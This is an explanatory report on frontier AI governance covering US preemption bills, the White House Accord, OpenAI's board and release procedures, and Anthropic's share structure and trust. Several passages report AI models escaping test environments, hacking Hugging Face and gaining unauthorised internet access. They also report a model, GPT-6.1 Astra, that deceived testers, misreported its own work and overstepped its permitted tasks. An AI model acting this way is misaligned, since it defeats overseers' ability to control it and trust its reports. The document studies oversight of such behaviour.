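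The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed limiting this further to "floor preemption", which would allow stricter state laws. If the federal act required one audit a year, for example, a state could require two. Obernolte hasn't endorsed the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

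As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes a broad ban on state rules unlikely. But they will have only 56 senators, so a stricter federal law would probably need votes from at least four Republicans, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The White House Accord

With no federal law in place, the administration turned to a pledge. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four things:

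1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and to fix problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

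Nobody can enforce these promises in court, because the accord is neither a statute nor a regulation and gives no one a contractual right to performance. It also sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to write the steps into law later. A company that falsely told investors it had passed an audit could still face a deception claim under existing law, based on the false statement rather than on the accord.

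The accord also lets the companies decide much of how they comply. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, noted that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The four promises also don't include publishing the auditor's findings. A company could therefore choose its own evaluator, agree on a narrow test and send the results only to its own directors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

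On 3 December, officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and set dates for implementation. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but there is still no penalty for missing one.

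The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance defended this policy on the day of the signing. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The best argument for this approach is probably speed. Six competitors accepted outside evaluation in a single document, while Congress has failed for more than a year to agree on anything. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as models change, without waiting for new legislation.

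Precedent supports the critics. President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, as Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes, and they didn't prevent the breaches by AI agents in 2026. Voluntary arrangements can also be secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish his administration's confidential framework for reviewing new models under his June order.

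Some companies have asked for binding law, but they don't all want the same one. CCIA and Leading the Future both call for a national standard, mainly to replace state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", and his company has put about $40 million into the campaign for stricter oversight.

Anthropic's support for regulation could also be self-interested, since an established company can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids putting start-ups at this disadvantage because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant for the largest models. The Act could still favour Anthropic over a large rival that had spent less on safety, but one purpose of a safety law is to make such companies spend more.

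## Boards and the power to stop a chief executive or a release

The White House Accord relies on a committee of each company's board to act on what auditors find. OpenAI's board, which had more power than any such committee, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The board's legal position was strong. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", which included the for-profit subsidiary that made ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to that subsidiary, but no investor could elect the nonprofit's directors or veto their decisions. The directors were free to dismiss Altman without consulting investors, and did so.

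On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit as president in response. Three more people left that day, including Pachocki, then the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

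Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On 20 November, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, also signed. He had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it.

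The employees also had money at stake. A planned share sale would have let them cash in stock at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because many may simply have trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly.

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any researchers, and Microsoft, which has no charitable mission, would have employed them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have concluded that that outcome was worse than taking Altman back.

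On 21 November 2023, OpenAI's board agreed to Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, lost their board seats. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft later received a seat as a non-voting observer.

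### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation into the dismissal. OpenAI (2023) said the two had interviewed several leading law firms before choosing WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. When they finished in March 2024, OpenAI released a summary but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

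In the summary, OpenAI said the lawyers had found that the old board acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. The lawyers criticised the board for hurrying, giving key stakeholders no warning, and dismissing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors.

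Altman then rejoined the board, along with three new directors. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

The summary confirms that the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him, but it doesn't settle whether their distrust was justified. It gives no example of anything they thought he had concealed. The finding that his conduct did not require removal is also a limited defence, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to hope that the review would support that deal. The findings may still be correct, but outsiders can't check them without the report.

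Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found no safety concerns behind the dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because directors get most of their information about a company from its chief executive, and being unable to rely on it is a problem whether or not any product is dangerous. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* the same month that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

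### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

A board that hears about a product from Twitter is too late to stop its launch. OpenAI has since written down a procedure for releasing its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it works as follows:

1. Staff test the model's abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders.
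2. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" threshold, at which it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, or a "Critical" one, at which it could open up entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group examines the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger protections.
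4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and can act without waiting for the group. The group must also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But overruling it in secret would be hard, because any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The procedure also partly solves Bovens's problem of many hands, since one identifiable person is responsible for each release.

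Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to document how they manage severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet those requirements, covers much smaller disasters than the company's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for who makes that judgement. OpenAI must therefore document more under the new laws, but its chief executive still makes the decision.

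### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee is the only part of this procedure with much independence from Altman. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced in September 2024 that the committee would become an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. At that time the committee and the full board shared the power to delay a release, according to The Decoder. California's memorandum of October 2025 gave the committee explicit authority to halt a release.

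Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, that the committee considers everyday problems with widely used systems as well as catastrophes. For instance, it could stop the release of a chatbot that was likely to damage users' mental health.

There is no publicly known case of the committee blocking a release. Kolter declined to say whether it ever had, citing confidentiality, according to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*. Even an unused power can make managers more careful, unless they expect the committee always to agree with them. Outsiders can't tell which is the case at OpenAI.

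Halting releases also doesn't address dangers that arise before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so there was no release to halt. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to know beforehand that the test environment was inadequate and use its other power, to require changes in safety procedures. It depends largely on management for that kind of information, as the 2023 board did.

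OpenAI strengthened the committee in September 2026 by adding Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company until 2021. A day after joining the Foundation's board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* also quotes his view that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI deserves credit for appointing someone willing to criticise it in public, but by Christiano's standard, the committee should at least disclose how often it has intervened.

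### Google and Meta

Google and Meta disclose even less. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same year leaves a "leadership team" to decide whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but doesn't name the team's members.

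Both companies publish these frameworks and some test results, but not the deliberations behind a particular release. Unlike OpenAI's memorandum, neither framework gives independent directors a specific power to halt a model. The boards of Alphabet and Meta keep their general authority over management, but the companies' founders control most of the shareholder votes.

### Policies that companies write for themselves

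All these procedures are easier to change than a law, because the company that has to follow them also writes them. For example, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

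Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace, while Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is serious, and anyone who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals should probably give it some weight. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt it. The new condition removes the promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

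The current policy still puts some limits on management. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explained that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already pose, the board and the trust that elects most of its directors must both explicitly approve it. Sharma thought these safeguards were substantive, but asked who would make sure that management obtained the approvals before going ahead.

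He also proposed that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If Anthropic's $70.7 billion in payments for the year to September 2027 were spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due during such a delay. Existing models would still earn money, so the delay would cost less than that. But a board that hasn't planned for those payments will find it harder to refuse a release.

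OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

The framework also had yet to specify adequate safeguards for models with Critical cyber abilities. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it had done so. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it thought its model Astra might already have reached it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

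On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had good evidence of improvement. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of them. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient, and it didn't need any outside body to agree.

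Revising a policy can strengthen it. OpenAI said it was adopting tougher protections and building them in earlier in development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Revisions also let a company correct mistakes from 2023.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI did stop work several times in 2026, accepting delays to its own work. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, after it had put new security requirements in place. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said staff would be unable to continue their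 work until the new standards were met. The added monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

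OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its internal checks can stop a product. The company had planned to release the model in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

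OpenAI made this announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show a new model. It was also losing large sums and had fallen behind its revenue targets. The decision counts against Lévesque's claim that money always wins over mission at AI companies.

The cost to OpenAI was limited, however. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had added two more models the week before, and that a spokesperson said others would follow soon. A model that misreports its own work might also have driven customers away, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to be cautious. And OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over its models' escapes, which would have made a bad release unusually embarrassing.

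The news reports also contain no sign that the committee overruled Altman. He had publicly endorsed slower development earlier in September, and management may have shelved the model on its own. If so, OpenAI's executives will sometimes accept a delay when their own tests go badly. No public case has yet tested whether the committee could impose a delay they opposed. It would probably have an easier task than the directors of 2023, since employees are less likely to threaten to resign over one postponed model than over the dismissal of their chief executive.

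## Founder shares and the trust at Anthropic, compared with Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's nonprofit directors could remove the chief executive themselves and had no duty to increase profits for investors. Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of them.

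Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against public benefit, mainly in decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic". The trust has elected a majority of the board since February 2026. When Anthropic prepared to go public, it added a special share for its founders as a second protection against outside investors.

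### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy only Class A:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
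| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

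Class N shares let Anthropic take money from its suppliers without giving them votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the listing and Google 13.4%. The lower figures of about 11% and 10% in other accounts probably also count shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. If Amazon sold its stock to an unaffiliated pension fund, the shares would generally convert to Class A and the fund could vote them, but its votes would come out of the same 49.9%.

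Suppliers can also influence Anthropic through their contracts, which set the conditions under which it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Why outside investors cannot win a vote

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish every outside evaluation of its models. Suppose also that the founders own a fifth of the Class A stock and vote against the proposal, while every other Class A holder votes for it.

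- The outside investors have four-fifths of 49.9%, or about 39.9% of the vote.
- The founders have the other 10% from their Class A stock and 50.1% from the Class F share, or about 60.1%.

The proposal fails even though every outside investor with a vote supports it. Even if the founders sold all their Class A stock, outsiders would have 49.9% of the vote and would still lose. Amazon and Google couldn't change the result because their shares carry no votes. Anthropic itself warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

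The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their vote. Financial Express, citing the amended prospectus, reports that each founder has between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some stock options and similar rights. Together they have about 1.7 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies that the founders' 1.7 billion shares are roughly 10%. Dario Amodei's stake is about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

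The gap between the founders' ownership and their voting power could grow. Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share keeps that percentage however many shares Anthropic issues or the founders sell, whereas founders with ordinary supervoting stock lose their majority if they sell enough of it.

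No single founder controls that share, however. Each of the seven gets one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei needs at least three others to agree with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders supported the pension fund's proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, and 70% of the Class A votes were in favour, then 70% of the Class F votes would also count in favour. Outside investors could then decide the result.

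The trust's share has no expiry date, but the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. According to KSL, the board would then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of it in any one year. Many companies once used staggered boards like this to resist hostile takeovers.

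### What the trust can do

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they can fill the other three seats and defeat any shareholder proposal, but they cannot choose a majority of the board.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. If the trustees thought he was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to act through the board:

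1. The trustees would ask the four directors they had elected to stop the release or to dismiss him.
2. If any of those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect replacements.
3. The four could then outvote the three directors elected by the founders' share.

Zinner mentions that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the trustees couldn't get it, they might have only three directors of their own choosing on a board of seven.

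The procedure also depends on the trustees finding out in time. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Anthropic's trustees are further from the company's daily work than its directors are. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House. Their reports might help, but replacing directors in the middle of a dispute would still take longer than releasing a model.

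The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

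Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support this view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of the four is known mainly for work in that field. However, standing up to a chief executive may depend more on independence and experience than on technical knowledge, and trustees can consult specialists.

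The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if a delay hurt its share price. But they choose their own successors and don't answer to voters or investors. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving so much power to five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought might preserve the company's mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

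### The controlled-company exemption

Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its directors. It uses the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. It says that most of its directors and all members of its audit and compensation committees are independent.

Anthropic created the trust as an independent check on the company, but because of the exemption, the trust's power also allows the company's president to sit on the committee that handles board nominations. The trustees must also notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee. Notice is much weaker than a veto, but it gives a founder a chance to object first.

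### How Anthropic could change or dissolve the trust

The trust's power over the board is worth little if the people it is meant to check can abolish it, and accounts of the prospectus differ on whose consent this would require. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

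Both could be right, because Class E stock gives employees a vote on certain limited matters, which may include changes to the trust. Overruling the trust may also mean something less drastic than dissolving it. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

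If the shareholder vote in NPR's account is the ordinary general vote, it adds no protection for the trust, because seven founders who agreed would already have 50.1% of the vote. A separate vote of employees or Class A holders would add real protection. If all seven founders must agree, any one of them can save the trust by refusing, but a rule requiring only a majority of them would be much easier to satisfy in a dispute.

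Employees might not defend the trust. NPR reports that they hold an estimated $232 billion of equity in the company, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. However, many people join Anthropic because they care about safety.

None of these accounts mentions a veto for the trustees over their own removal. The founders might therefore be able to influence the trust without abolishing it, since trustees who expected to lose a confrontation could avoid starting one. But dissolving a safety body during a dispute about safety would embarrass a company that has built its reputation on caution, so the founders would probably try to persuade the trustees first.

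The possibility of removing the trust predates the listing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the charter, found that stockholders could change the trust if their vote reached a special threshold. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, in which a group of scholars summarised their own paper, called this power a "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors. If NPR's account is correct, investors now need every founder's agreement to use this power, which makes the trust safer from investors than it was but more dependent on the founders.

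Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who doesn't care about its mission. In that case, KSL reports, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions only require directors to balance the mission against other interests, so such an owner could choose directors who gave the mission very little weight.

### The argument for insulating the founders

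The founders argue that investors threaten the mission and that they are its best guardians. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. If an ordinary company delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders might campaign to replace its directors. At Anthropic, such a campaign could succeed only with the support of the founders or the trust.

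Anthropic has shown some willingness to accept such delays. In April 2026, it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In June, it released a related model, Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, but kept Mythos restricted to selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them hold Mythos back, but that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. A company that had fallen behind might find it harder to wait. Because the trust and the founders agreed, the case doesn't show what the trust could do against the founders' wishes.

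Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the founders still have their own interest in the share price. Each has a stake worth about $20 billion, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80% of it. Anthropic will probably need to raise more money to pay for its computing commitments, and a lower share price would make that more expensive. Tallarita expects investors to pressure the company if safety decisions hurt its profits. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

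Four of the seven founders must agree on how to use the Class F share, so they might check one another. NDTV's opinion article *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that groupthink is more likely. The seven have worked together since leaving OpenAI, and former employees told the writer that people at Anthropic found it hard to contradict the prevailing view of existential risk. These anonymous recollections are weak evidence about how the founders vote in private. Still, because the founders are friends who built the company together, they are a less independent check on one another than strangers would be.

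Another objection is that guardians who can override investors may do too much. *Ben & Jerry's Risk* takes its main example from the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give a self-perpetuating group of independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, lawsuits followed and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

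The scholars see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the four directors who removed Altman as chief executive nearly destroyed the business, and three of them then lost their seats. Two cases are not much evidence, and the WilmerHale review attributed Altman's dismissal to mistrust, not safety concerns. But the paper identifies a real weakness in the usual argument for mission guardians, which depends on a guardian with enough power using it well. Anthropic's trust has to work through directors who also owe duties to shareholders, so it is probably less likely to cause a sudden crisis, but it is also slower to stop a release.

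### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Giving founders extra votes is now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. Over the previous 45 years, the share was about 10%.

Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes of stock had beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may help a company plan for the long term. But founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on more votes, so the figures don't establish that control caused the better returns. They also measure only returns to shareholders, not safety.

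Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). That lets him elect the entire board, and Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust that can appoint directors against his wishes.

Zuckerberg's control has also protected him from shareholders who wanted more caution. Activist investors spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. Even a successful shareholder proposal might not have changed Meta's products, since such proposals are often only advisory. But the case complicates Anthropic's argument for insulation, because a founder with voting control can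 ignore investors who think a product is dangerous as well as those who want it released faster.

Alphabet spreads control a little more widely. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of its Class B stock, which has ten votes a share, while Class A has one and Class C has none. Together they have slightly more than half the votes, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome, much as they could at Anthropic if its founders were deadlocked. But when Page and Brin agree, they can elect every director, whereas Anthropic's founders can elect only three of seven.

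At SpaceX, supervoting stock gives Elon Musk sole control. At Anthropic, Amodei's fellow founders could outvote him, and the trust could elect directors willing to dismiss him. Musk faces neither risk, because any director who opposed him would need his votes to stay on the board.

Shareholders who can't win a vote may still be able to sue, usually through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf against its directors. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies block such suits by anyone with less than 3% of the stock, which would be $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. In Delaware, shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty.

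## State attorneys general and the enforcement of a public mission

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors who neglect its mission, but they may profit from the neglect. A charity has no shareholders, so the state enforces its purpose. A charity controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation, which gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's structure. They had no such say at Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, which are not charities.

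### Who can enforce a mission

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Its nonprofit is chartered in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also oversees OpenAI, because that office supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

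Either attorney general can question the charity's directors and take them to court, but the public can't compel an attorney general to act. A charity's own directors can usually sue too, and donors can sometimes enforce conditions they attached to a gift, but a member of the public can't sue just because the charity is meant to benefit "all of humanity."

Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations leaves enforcement to investors. To sue over the directors' balancing duty, shareholders must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured in October 2025, so shareholders would have needed about $10 billion of stock to sue. If OpenAI went public, they would need only $2 million.

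Shareholders who met the threshold would then face a test that favors directors. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board releases a model after a worrying safety test. If the directors read the results, discussed them and had no personal conflict, they would probably win unless the release was close to irrational, because a court wouldn't ask whether they had given safety enough weight.

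Under the statute, a director doesn't have a conflict of interest in such decisions merely because they own the company's stock. Directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help. The company must report to its shareholders on that purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone check it.

### How OpenAI's restructuring changed

OpenAI's nonprofit created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company.

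In December 2024, OpenAI proposed having a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder without control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the attorneys general would then have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because they could oversee it only through the nonprofit.

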